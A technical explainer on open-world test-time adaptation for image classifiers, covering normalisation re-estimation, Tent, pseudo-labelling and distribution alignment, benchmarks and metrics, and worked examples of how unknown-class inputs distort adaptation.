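# Open-world test-time adaptation: telling strong from weak out-of-distribution inputs

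## How a model adapts to test data, and what it assumes about that data

Test-time adaptation (TTA), sometimes called test-time training (TTT), is a family of methods that keep updating a trained machine-learning model after deployment, using only the unlabelled inputs it has to process anyway. They address a common failure, in which a classifier trained on one kind of image performs poorly on another, for example after a hospital buys a different scanner, dirt settles on a lens, or a car drives into a sandstorm. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) gives these examples and points out that such conditions usually last for many images in a row. The unlabelled stream therefore carries information about what has changed.

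Weak out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs in the test stream show the model's training classes under changed conditions. Strong OOD inputs belong to none of those classes, and learning from them can damage the model. Most of the evidence on telling the two apart comes from image classifiers.

Problems begin when the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ differs between the source data, on which the model trained, and the target data, which it meets later. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) writes this as $p(x_t, y_t) \neq p(x_s, y_s)$. The large majority of TTA methods deal only with covariate shift, a special case in which the inputs change, $p(x_t) \neq p(x_s)$, but the relation between an input and its label does not, $p(y_t|x_t) = p(y_s|x_s)$. For example, fog changes how a dog looks in an image, but the correct label is still "dog".

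### From an image to a prediction

Take a classifier that its makers trained on ten classes of small photographs, dogs and trucks among them, and a camera that now sends it foggy images in batches of 200. For each image the layers of the network compute a feature vector $z = f(x)$, a list of numbers that summarises the image. The last layer turns the features into one score per class, the logit $l_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c$, where $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and offset for class $c$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

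$$p_c = \frac{e^{l_c}}{\sum_k e^{l_k}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the prediction. How sure the prediction is depends on how the rest of the probability spreads out, and entropy measures that spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Their entropy is 0.83, compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three equal probabilities. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the prediction unchanged but cuts the entropy to 0.44. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so the model can't indicate that an input belongs to none of them. Li and Shelhamer (2026) make this point in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, where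 they say that softmax forces a class on every input.

One more component matters here. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which standardise each channel (one of the parallel feature maps inside a layer) and then rescale it:

$$\bar{a} = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad a' = \gamma \bar{a} + \beta$$

Here $a$ is an activation, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns in training. After deployment the network normally uses fixed values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the training set. Fog changes the activations, so normalising with these stored values no longer gives them zero mean and unit variance, which all the later layers depend on.

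### Three ways to adapt

The cheapest repair is to compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ afresh from the foggy images. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, so Schneider and colleagues blend it with the stored source value:

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\mu_t$$

and likewise for the variance. Here $n$ is the number of test images and $N$ sets how many images' worth of trust the source statistics get; with $N = 16$ and $n = 8$ they count for two thirds. No labels come into it, and no gradients either. On ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, the accuracy of a standard 50-layer network (ResNet-50) rose from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight. It reached 50.7% when the statistics came from all 50,000 images with the same corruption. That is a large gain for so little work, though it depends on the network: for models pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images Schneider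 and colleagues found almost no benefit, and a small loss for the largest one.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a learning step. Their method, also called Tent, discards the source statistics, normalises with those of the current batch, and then takes a gradient step that lowers the mean entropy of the batch's predictions:

$$L = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} H(p(x)), \qquad \gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta}$$

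$B$ is the batch and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Adaptation changes only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. In the paper's experiments, updating all the parameters never improved on the unadapted model.

The case for making a model more confident in its predictions is empirical. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often right and that heavier corruption raised entropy, so increasing confidence has a fair chance of increasing accuracy. On ImageNet-C, Tent reduced error to 44.0%, against 49.9% for re-estimating the normalisation statistics alone. On CIFAR-10-C, re-estimating the statistics cut error from 40.8% to 17.3% and entropy minimisation cut it further to 14.3%, so most of the improvement came from the new statistics. Entropy minimisation can also make a model less accurate. When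 a classifier trained on handwritten digits was adapted to photographed house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Entropy has a degenerate minimum too. A model that assigns every image to "truck" with complete certainty scores a perfect zero. Many later methods guard against this with a second term, which Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, write as

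$$L = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} H(p(x)) - \lambda H(\bar{p})$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction over the batch and $\lambda$ a weight. Each single prediction should be sharp, but the batch as a whole should spread over the classes.

Self-training on pseudo-labels takes another route. The model's own prediction $\hat{y}$ stands in for the missing label, and the update treats it as true. In the version that Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Open-World Test-Time Training*, take as their starting point, each known class has a prototype $p_k$, a vector that represents the class in feature space. The loss for one image with features $z$ is

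$$L_{PC} = -\log \frac{\exp(\langle p_{\hat{y}}, z\rangle / \delta)}{\sum_l \exp(\langle p_l, z\rangle / \delta)}$$

The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and $\delta$ is a temperature that sharpens the comparison. Suppose the foggy image has similarity 0.8 to the dog prototype and 0.6 to the cat prototype, and no other class is close. With $\delta = 0.1$, the value Li and colleagues use, the fraction is about 0.88. A gradient step then changes the network so that the image's features move towards "dog" and away from "cat". Over many batches, these steps draw the test features into tight clusters around the prototypes. If the animal is actually a cat, the same step reinforces the mistake, a problem known as confirmation bias.

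Distribution alignment does without a label for each image, at least in its simplest form. Before deployment the makers record the mean $\mu_s$ and covariance $\Sigma_s$ of the source features; the covariance describes how much the features vary and which of them vary together. During testing the system estimates $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ on the incoming data and changes the network until the two sets of statistics agree. One loss is a plain sum of squared differences:

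$$\|\mu_t - \mu_s\|_2^2 + \|\Sigma_t - \Sigma_s\|_F^2$$

Su, Xu and Jia (2022), in *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, prefer to treat both sets of features as Gaussian distributions and minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For $d$-dimensional Gaussians it has a closed form:

$$D_{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{|\Sigma_t|}{|\Sigma_s|} - d + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_t^{-1}\Sigma_s) + (\mu_t - \mu_s)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1}(\mu_t - \mu_s)\right]$$

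The divergence is zero exactly when the means and covariances match. It also determines how much a difference in the means counts relative to a difference in the covariances, which the squared version leaves unspecified.

A single batch holds too few images to estimate a large covariance matrix, so Su and colleagues keep running estimates. Each new batch moves the mean by

$$\mu^t = \mu^{t-1} + a^t \sum_{x_i \in B}\left(f(x_i) - \mu^{t-1}\right)$$

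with $a^t$ equal to one over the number of images so far. Left alone, $a^t$ would shrink until new batches had no influence and the gradient vanished, so they stop it from falling below a fixed floor. Their full method, TTAC, also matches each class's cluster to the same class in the source data. For that it needs pseudo-labels after all, and it filters out the doubtful ones first.

### The one-pass protocol

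Reported gains depend heavily on when a method may use the test data. Su and colleagues found that papers on test-time training followed quite different rules, and they proposed a strict one. In one-pass adaptation, inputs arrive in sequence, the system must answer each one immediately, and later inputs may not influence earlier answers. Any looser protocol is multi-pass, such as updating on the whole test set for several epochs before predicting. They also separate methods that change the original training, for example by adding an auxiliary task, from methods that work with an already trained model. Li and colleagues adopt both restrictions, testing each method on an ordinary trained model with one pass through the test stream.

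In Tent, each normalisation layer computes its statistics from the current batch during the forward pass, and the model outputs its predictions before the gradient step updates $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The update therefore affects only later batches. Images within a batch still share normalisation statistics, so the prediction for one image can depend on the others in its batch.

Tent's error on ImageNet-C was 44.0% online and 42.3% when it updated first and predicted afterwards. Its CIFAR figures above are offline, and the 50.7% accuracy that Schneider and colleagues reached with all 50,000 images available is not a one-pass result either.

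Domain adaptation, the older field from which much of this comes, trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together before making any predictions. A related setting, source-free domain adaptation, drops the source data but still processes the entire target set before evaluation. This extra access to data can reduce error considerably. On the shift from handwritten digits to house numbers, where Tent failed, a domain adaptation method that Wang and colleagues ran for comparison reached 38.7% error. But the target data has to be collected first, and there is no time for that when a car drives into a sandstorm.

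### The closed-set assumption

All the formulas so far assume that every test image belongs to a class the model already knows. If the source classes are $\{1, \dots, C_s\}$ and the test classes are $\{1, \dots, C_t\}$, this closed-set assumption means $C_t = C_s$. Open-set or open-world adaptation allows $C_t > C_s$, so the system must classify images from known classes and reject the others.

Tent assumes in two places that every test input belongs to a known class. First, it minimises entropy, which moves probability towards one of the known classes. This makes sense only if one of them is right. If the known classes are things like dogs and trucks, none of them is right for a photograph of a house number, but the loss still falls when the model becomes sure of one. Second, Tent computes its normalisation statistics from the test batch. Suppose a channel averages 0 on source images, and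 fog raises this to 1 for the known classes. If half the batch comes from unknown classes that average 5, the batch mean is 3. Subtracting it moves the known-class average to −2, which is further from the source average of 0 than it was before the adjustment.

Prototype self-training also assumes that every test image belongs to a known class. It pseudo-labels each image with the most similar known class, however poor the match, and the loss then pulls the image's features towards that class's prototype. The softmax over prototypes divides all the probability among the known classes, leaving none for an unknown class.

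Distribution alignment updates the network so that $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ match the source values, which is sensible if changed conditions are the only reason they differ. When new classes cause part of the gap, the loss still penalizes all of it, and the arithmetic of the fog example applies here too. Even with a closed set, matching pooled statistics assumes a similar mix of classes, since a batch containing only dogs would also have a different mean from the source data.

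### Test material

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced the standard tests of changed conditions in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). The tests are based on three image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 hold small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images each. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of artificial corruption (noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts) to the test or validation images at five severities, which gives CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. The mildest corruptions are barely visible, and TTA papers mostly report results at the most severe level, 5. Four further corruptions, including speckle noise, are for tuning, so that methods need not be tuned on the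 test corruptions.

Good results on the small images still need to be checked on large ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), which describes the same ImageNet-C, warns that robustness on corrupted 32 × 32 pixel images does not predict robustness on larger ones.

To represent unknown classes, researchers add images from a second dataset. SVHN (Street View House Numbers), whose test set contains 26,032 colour photographs of digits, shares no class with CIFAR. CIFAR-100 can also supply the unknown images for a model trained on CIFAR-10, and makes a harder test because its images look more like CIFAR-10's. For ImageNet models, researchers use ImageNet-O, whose classes are absent from ImageNet but resemble some that are present, as garlic bread resembles hot dogs. Gao and colleagues apply the same corruption to the unknown images as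 to the known ones, creating SVHN-C and ImageNet-O-C, while Li and colleagues leave SVHN clean. This difference matters when comparing their results, because Gao and colleagues hold that unknown images are harder to detect when they carry the same corruption. Both groups use equal numbers of known and unknown images.

### Measures

To reject anything, a system needs an OOD score for each input, higher for inputs that look unknown, and a threshold above which it rejects. Li and colleagues then compute two shares. Known-class accuracy, $Acc_S$, is the share of known-class images that end up with the correct label. Rejection accuracy, $Acc_N$, is the share of strong OOD images that the system rejects. Their harmonic mean sums up the pair:

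$$Acc_H = \frac{2 \cdot Acc_S \cdot Acc_N}{Acc_S + Acc_N}$$

The harmonic mean is low when either accuracy is low. For accuracies of 90% and 10%, it is 18%, whereas the plain average, which Li and Shelhamer report as "mixed" accuracy, is 50%.

Known-class accuracy is hard to compare across papers because they differ in how they score a known-class image that the system wrongly rejects. Li and colleagues count it as an error. In one of their tests, an unadapted model classified 70.6% of CIFAR-10-C correctly, and turning on the rejection step, with SVHN in the stream, lowered the figure to 60.9%. Gao and colleagues report accuracy without any rejection, so their figures are higher for a reason unrelated to adaptation.

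Other measures don't require choosing a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random strong OOD input scores higher than a random known-class input; 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Many papers also report FPR@TPR95, the share of strong OOD inputs accepted as known when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class inputs. Neither measures whether known-class inputs are labeled correctly.

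Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) defined the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. For each confidence threshold, it plots the share of known-class inputs that are both accepted and correctly labelled against the share of unknown inputs that are accepted as a known class. TTA papers usually quote the area under the curve. *OpenAUC* (2022) proves that such an area equals the probability that, given one known-class and one unknown input picked at random, the known one gets its correct label and also has the lower OOD score.

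Nine images are enough to see the measures come apart. The threshold is 0.5.

| Image | Truth | Classifier's label | OOD score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | known | correct | 0.10 | accepted, correct |
| B | known | correct | 0.20 | accepted, correct |
| C | known | wrong | 0.30 | accepted, wrong |
| D | known | correct | 0.40 | accepted, correct |
| E | known | correct | 0.70 | rejected |
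| F | unknown | (any) | 0.35 | accepted |
| G | unknown | (any) | 0.60 | rejected |
| H | unknown | (any) | 0.80 | rejected |
| I | unknown | (any) | 0.90 | rejected |

Known-class accuracy is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Without the rejection step it would be 80%, since E has the right label. Rejection accuracy is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and the harmonic mean of the two is 66.7%. AUROC is 85%, because the unknown image scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs of one known and one unknown image (F scores higher than A, B and C, G scores higher than every known image except E, and H and I score higher than all five known images). The OSCR area excludes the four of those 17 pairs that contain C, whose label is wrong, which leaves 13 out of 20, or 65%.

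A method can therefore have a respectable AUROC but a mediocre OSCR, and neither score guarantees a usable system. *GHOST* (2025), a paper on open-set recognition, cautions that the area under the OSCR curve shares many of AUROC's problems, because it combines all possible thresholds, while a deployed system must use one.

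## Weak and strong out-of-distribution inputs

Computing rejection accuracy, AUROC and OSCR requires a label for each test image that marks it as known or unknown. Li and colleagues make this distinction by class. For a CIFAR-10 model, a foggy image of a dog is weak OOD because dog is one of the model's classes, while an image of a house number is strong OOD because it belongs to none of them. They also count random noise as strong OOD.

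The system only has to put every strong out-of-distribution input into a single reject class, without telling the unknown classes apart. Li and colleagues see little sense in sorting these inputs further when the contamination could be anything.

The words "weak" and "strong" suggest a difference of degree, which the class rule doesn't measure. Li and colleagues mix the two senses when they write that some strong inputs are not "strong enough". Their example is a CIFAR-10 model adapting to CIFAR-10-C, where images from CIFAR-100-C are much harder to filter out than random noise, although both are strong OOD under the class rule.

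### Two meanings of "out"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "out", as Gao and colleagues explain. In research on OOD detection it means outside the known classes. In research on OOD generalisation, which tries to make models cope with changed conditions, it means outside the known range of appearances. A foggy dog is therefore in-distribution for one group of researchers and out-of-distribution for the other. Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of data:

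| | Appearance as in training | Shifted appearance |
|---|---|---|
| **Known class** | in-distribution (ID): a clear photo of a dog | covariate-shifted ID (csID): a dog in fog |
| **Unknown class** | OOD: a clear photo of a wolf | covariate-shifted OOD (csOOD): a wolf in fog |

Weak OOD inputs are csID. Strong OOD inputs include everything in the bottom row, plus noise, which has no cell because it has no class.

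Real datasets fit the table only roughly. Gao and colleagues place the unknown images of Li and colleagues in the bottom left cell, which requires the same style as the training data. But close-up crops of house numbers hardly share the style of CIFAR-10's photographs, even when uncorrupted. CIFAR-100-C, the difficult case above, clearly belongs in the bottom right.

Whether an input is weak or strong OOD also depends on the model's classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) uses SVHN house numbers as covariate-shifted in-distribution (csID) data for a classifier of handwritten digits. A photographed 7 is a weak OOD input for that classifier because 7 is one of its classes. The same photograph would be a strong OOD input for a classifier with no digit classes.

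### Near and far

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as two axes. Covariate shift has its usual definition, a change in $P(X)$ with $P(C|X)$ fixed, where $X$ is the input and $C$ its class. Semantic shift is defined as the reverse, a change in $P(C|X)$ with $P(X)$ fixed. This is an idealisation, since photographs of a new class nearly always change $P(X)$ as well. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) uses a condition that is easier to apply, that the test and training classes do not overlap, and places no restriction on how the images look.

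When a single distance combines both axes, a threshold on it can reject a known class along with an unknown one. Suppose the average clear dog is at $(0, 0)$, where the first coordinate records a change of class and the second a change of appearance. A clear wolf, the unknown input, is at $(1, 0)$, and a dog in thick fog is at $(0, 4)$. The wolf is at distance 1 and the foggy dog at distance 4, so any threshold that rejects the wolf also rejects the dog.

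In the same fog, the wolf is at $(1, 4)$. Its distance from the clear dogs is $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.12$, compared with 4 for the foggy dog, so the same class difference now adds only 0.12 to the distance. Measured from the centre of the foggy dogs, the foggy wolf is again at distance 1 and the average foggy dog is at 0. Good adaptation would move the reference point to this new centre, but finding it requires identifying which images are dogs.

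If a test mixes clean images of unknown classes with foggy images of known ones, a detector could do well by treating fog as the sign of a known class. It would separate a clear image of a wolf, an unknown class, from a foggy image of a dog, a known one, but it would mistake a foggy wolf for a known class.

Papers also use "near" and "far" in different ways. Yang, Zhou and Liu describe their near and far groups as two levels of covariate shift, both with unknown classes. For the digit classifier, the near group contains letters and clothing on backgrounds like those of the training digits, and the far group contains textures, objects and scenes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, sorts the unknown data for CIFAR-10 by content. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced set of ImageNet images) are near because they also show specific objects, while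 digits, textures and scenes are far because they differ in both meaning and low-level image statistics. For ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied classes, Zhang, Yang and colleagues found no clear way to rank unknown classes by meaning, so they grouped datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Near OOD in the ImageNet benchmark therefore means difficult OOD, so it would be circular to explain the difficulty by the nearness.

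How far out of distribution CIFAR-100-C is depends on the reference point. For a CIFAR-10 model, Yang, Zhou and Liu list CIFAR-100 as near OOD and its corrupted version, CIFAR-100-C, as far OOD, which makes sense if distance is measured from the clean training images. Li and colleagues cite the same corrupted images as hard to filter out, because the known images in their stream are corrupted too.

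### Keeping the foggy dog in

Most tests of OOD detection leave out shifted images of known classes (csID) or count them as OOD. Yang, Zhou and Liu object that this contradicts machine learning's basic aim of working beyond the training data. They proposed full-spectrum OOD detection, in which the detector must accept both training-like and csID images and reject near and far OOD images. This doesn't require the model to update itself. Open-set adaptation has the same goal but also updates the model, so there is a risk that a wrong decision changes it.

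Zhang and colleagues adopt the full-spectrum setting in OpenOOD and state that a blurry dog should still count as a dog. This known-class rule doesn't follow from their general definition of OOD and has to be added separately. The definition counts a distribution as OOD if, for any share of its probability below 100%, some region holds more than that share and practically none of the reference distribution's probability. A car among animal pictures qualifies, but taken literally, so does a dog under heavy pixel noise, because clean photographs almost never produce such an image.

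Yang, Zhou and Liu give a medical example in which the distinction matters but is hard to draw. Their classifier detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one Spanish region. X-rays from other sources count as csID, and the model should handle them. The near OOD group consists of 200 X-rays of bones and 544 CT scans from a COVID-19 collection. The bone images clearly lie outside the task, but a CT scan of a patient with COVID-19 shows a known disease using a different machine, so it could equally be called a severe covariate shift. The paper treats it as a different class, which is a decision about what the classifier is for.

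### Four hard cases

A pickup truck is a strong OOD input for a CIFAR-10 model, even though CIFAR-10 has the classes "truck" and "automobile". *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky's documentation page, states that "truck" covers only big trucks, "automobile" covers sedans, SUVs and similar cars, and neither includes pickups. CIFAR-100 has a pickup class with 100 test images, so when the full CIFAR-100 test set supplies the unknowns, 1% of them are pickups, and classifying one as "truck" counts as an error.

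The documentation excludes pickups from "truck", but the model never sees it. The training images contained no pickups, so no example taught the model that the class excludes them. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a more extreme version of this problem. A classifier that has learned only "dog" and "vehicle" might in effect separate animals from vehicles. A cat is then a new class by name, but it could also pass for an unusual member of the broader class the model learned. To keep such cases out of their own dataset, they widened each ImageNet class as far as the other classes allowed and chose unknown classes outside the widened ones. Wang, Vaze and Han go further and consider datasets like CIFAR, which have no explicit taxonomy, poorly suited to defining semantic shift at all. That seems too strong for pickups, which the documentation explicitly excludes, but it doesn't address most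 borderline objects.

An image of a dog blurred past recognition is weak OOD by origin, and a corrupted dataset keeps the label "dog" however heavy the blur. The image would not have qualified for CIFAR-10 itself. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which describes the collection, gives two conditions for including an image: it must have one dominant instance of a class, and the object must be easy to identify. Once the blur has removed every trace of the dog, the same grey smear could have come from a cat or a deer. The label still correctly records the image's origin, but it can't be inferred from the pixels. The best possible classifier would spread its probability over all of these classes, but entropy minimisation would still push towards one.

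Li and colleagues count pure noise as strong OOD, but the condition that test and training classes don't overlap doesn't apply to it, because noise has no class label. Pure noise is also the end of a continuous path. Adding a little noise to the dog image produces an ordinary CIFAR-10-C image, and adding more eventually makes it indistinguishable from noise with no dog behind it. Under the class rule, every image on this path is weak OOD except the pure noise at the end.

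An image can contain both a known and an unknown object, such as a dog next to a lawn-mower. Under CIFAR-10's labelling rules, this image is a dog if the dog is the dominant object. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) mentions that annotators were also told that an image should not contain two objects of its class. Images from a deployed camera need not follow either rule. In larger collections, the label may name either object. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky point to "scuba diver", a class in the usual 1,000-class ImageNet, and "aqualung", a class found only in the larger ImageNet-21K. Nearly all the aqualung pictures show a diver wearing one. If these pictures are used as the unknown images, the evaluation penalises a model for correctly recognising the diver.

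### Grading the shift

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take such cases as evidence that it is a mistake to ask whether an image is OOD as a yes-or-no question. They compare the question to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. They measure how far each image has shifted from the training distribution instead of deciding where OOD begins.

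Their measurements start from CLIP, a model that places pictures and matching texts close together in a shared feature space. They rotate each feature vector $f$ of length $l$ with a learned orthogonal matrix $W$ and cut the result in two:

$$f_{sem} = (fW)_{1:l/2}, \qquad f_{cov} = (fW)_{l/2+1:l}$$

The first half should respond to what the picture shows, and the second to how it looks. Text is enough to learn $W$, because it is easy to edit one property at a time. Each training step uses a standard text $T$, a text $T^{ss}$ in which only the class has changed, and a text $T^{cs}$ in which only the style has changed. The loss for the semantic half is

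$$L_{sem} = \mathrm{dist}(T_{sem}, T^{cs}_{sem}) - \mathrm{dist}(T_{sem}, T^{ss}_{sem}) + \alpha$$

where dist is cosine distance and $\alpha$ a margin. Lowering it brings the restyled text closer in the semantic half and pushes the text with the new class away. The loss for the covariate half swaps the two roles. Since CLIP aligns texts with pictures, the same $W$ then works on image features.

The semantic shift of a test image is its distance to the nearest image in the 1,000-class ImageNet:

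$$D_{sem}(x) = \min_{x'} \, \mathrm{dist}\left(f_{sem}(x), f_{sem}(x')\right)$$

with $x'$ running over the ImageNet images, and the covariate shift works the same way with $f_{cov}$. Long and colleagues cut each scale into eight levels, which divides ImageNet-21K into 64 subsets, some of them too small to use. At the low end of the semantic scale are subspecies of animals that the model knows. At the high end are objects such as gaskets.

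For most of the eight detectors tested, AUROC rose by nearly 40% between the lowest semantic level and the highest. With the model's highest softmax probability as the score, the gain was about 5.6 points per level. A benchmark that labels all these images "OOD" hides this difference, and its result depends on the mix. With the known images held fixed, the AUROC for a mixture of unknown images is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts. If a detector reaches 60% on subspecies and 95% on gaskets, it gets 77.5% on an even mixture and 91.5% on a test set with 90% gaskets, though both test sets are legitimate.

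This is a good argument for reporting results by level, but a less convincing one against the label. The grades miss whatever CLIP misses, and they don't settle whether an image at level three should be rejected. Some of the examples also show bad labelling more than vagueness. Long and colleagues mention "African bush elephant" counted as unknown beside the known class "African elephant", and an athlete counted as unknown although he wears a T-shirt, which is a known class. Careful sorting can remove many of these mistakes, including the elephant, though the pickup would remain a borderline case. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that ImageNet-O, a common source of unknown images, contains "pastry dough" although ImageNet has a class "dough". For their own dataset, they removed all broader and narrower versions of the known classes, spent 20 hours choosing 637 distinguishable classes by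 hand and another six hours reviewing the images, and ended with 31,807 pictures.

### Unknown, wrong or useless to learn from

A rival view defines out-of-distribution inputs by the model's predictions instead of a list of classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky distinguish new-class detection from failure detection. New-class detection means identifying images that belong to none of the training classes, and the correct answer is the same for every model with those classes. Failure detection means identifying images for which the model's prediction is wrong. Under this view, an image is in-distribution if the model classifies it correctly and out-of-distribution otherwise.

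New-class detection and failure detection should flag different numbers of images in the same stream. In the test by Li and colleagues, the unadapted model classified 70.6% of the CIFAR-10-C images correctly. With an equal number of house-number images mixed in, new-class detection should flag 50% of the stream. Failure detection should also flag the misclassified known images, which make up another 14.7% of the stream, for a total of 64.7%. If adaptation raised known-class accuracy to 80%, that total would fall to 60% for the same images.

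Advocates of failure detection argue that a driver is no safer when the car misclassifies a known object than when it mislabels an unknown one. New-class detection is useful for other purposes, such as collecting examples of a class to add to the model later. The choice between the two goals also affects which detectors score well. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky report that no recent detector beats the plain softmax probability at failure detection.

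Adaptation needs an answer to another question, whether learning from the input will make the model better. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, come close to it. They argue that some shifted data are corrupt or irrelevant and should go, while others offer a chance to adapt, and that a single OOD score lumps them together. They don't measure whether an update helps, but one can write down what that means. Let $R(\theta)$ be the model's loss on later known-class images with their true labels, and let $L(x)$ be the unlabelled loss that drives adaptation. One step with a small learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters to $\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L(x)$, and then

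$$R(\theta) - R(\theta') \approx \eta \, \nabla R(\theta) \cdot \nabla L(x)$$

The input helps if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Whether they do depends on the loss and the current model as much as on the image. Nobody can compute $\nabla R$ at test time, because it requires the missing labels.

The channel described earlier averages 0 on source images and 1 on known classes in fog. If a system carries its normalisation statistics over from one batch to the next, and its latest batch contained only foggy pickups averaging 1.2, it will subtract 1.2 from the next foggy dogs and trucks. That leaves them at −0.2, much closer to the source average than the 1 they would have had without correction. The pickups' statistics helped correct for fog even though pickups are an unknown class and every prediction for them was wrong. A batch of house numbers averaging 5 would have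 left the dogs and trucks at −4.

Self-training on pseudo-labels gives different answers for the same images. The table shows the likely effect on later images of known classes, all in fog.

| Input | Known class? | Prediction right? | Updating the statistics | Self-training on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, predicted "dog" | yes | yes | helps | helps |
| Dog, predicted "cat" | yes | no | helps | harms |
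| Pickup, predicted "truck" | no | no | helps | uncertain; also makes pickups harder to reject |
| House number, predicted "truck" | no | no | harms | harms |

Images from a known class can be unsuitable for adaptation even when the model classifies them correctly. For example, a batch containing only dogs skews the statistics. The benchmarks label images as weak or strong by their class, so a method can get every label right and still learn from unsuitable images.

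## How inputs of unknown classes damage adaptation

An image of an unknown class can mislead an adaptation method at any step that uses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the damage to wrong normalisation statistics and to entropy minimisation on images of unknown classes, while Li and colleagues attribute it to pseudo-labels and distribution alignment. Small numerical examples can show how each cause works.

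### Normalisation statistics

Take one channel in which known-class inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and unknown inputs have mean 4 and variance 1, with equal numbers of both. The batch mean is 2. The batch variance is 5, of which 1 comes from the spread inside each group and 4 from the distance of 2 between each group's mean and the batch mean. Normalisation turns a known input at 0 into

$$\frac{0 - 2}{\sqrt{5}} \approx -0.89$$

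when it should have stayed at 0. In many networks the next operation sets negative values to zero. If the activations follow a normal distribution and the layer adds no shift of its own, half of the known inputs should come through as positive. With the contaminated statistics an activation has to exceed 2 to do so, and only about 2.3% of known inputs reach that. The channel then carries almost no information about the known classes.

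With 10% unknown inputs the batch mean is 0.4 and the variance 2.44, and the same known input moves only to −0.26.

Images of unknown classes distort the batch mean in the forward pass, even without a learning step. Leaving them out of the loss therefore doesn't help if they still count towards the mean. Gao and colleagues add that the gradient step then adjusts the normalization layer's scale and shift parameters using the wrong statistics.

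### Entropy minimisation

What an entropy step does to an unknown image follows from the derivative of the entropy with respect to the logits. Softmax has the derivative $\partial p_k / \partial l_c = p_k(\mathbb{1}[k=c] - p_c)$, where the bracket is 1 if $k = c$ and 0 otherwise. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial l_c} = -\sum_k (\log p_k + 1)\,\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial l_c} = -p_c(\log p_c + H)$$

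Gradient descent moves against this derivative, so it raises the logit of each class for which $\log p_c > -H$ and lowers the others.

Suppose a model with three known classes gives an unknown image the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The entropy is 1.089, and its derivatives with respect to the logits are −0.069 for the first class and +0.035 for each of the others. A gradient descent step of size 1 directly on the logits raises the first probability to 0.425 and lowers the other two to about 0.287.

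The formula depends only on the probabilities, so the adaptation step raises the probability of the first class regardless of what the image shows. When the image is a house number, which belongs to none of the known classes, the first class leads by 0.4 to 0.3 only by accident, and the step widens that lead.

### Pseudo-labels

Self-training works despite some wrong labels as long as enough of the others are right. Adding an equal number of images from unknown classes to CIFAR-10-C halves the unadapted model's share of correct pseudo-labels, from 70.6% to 35.3%.

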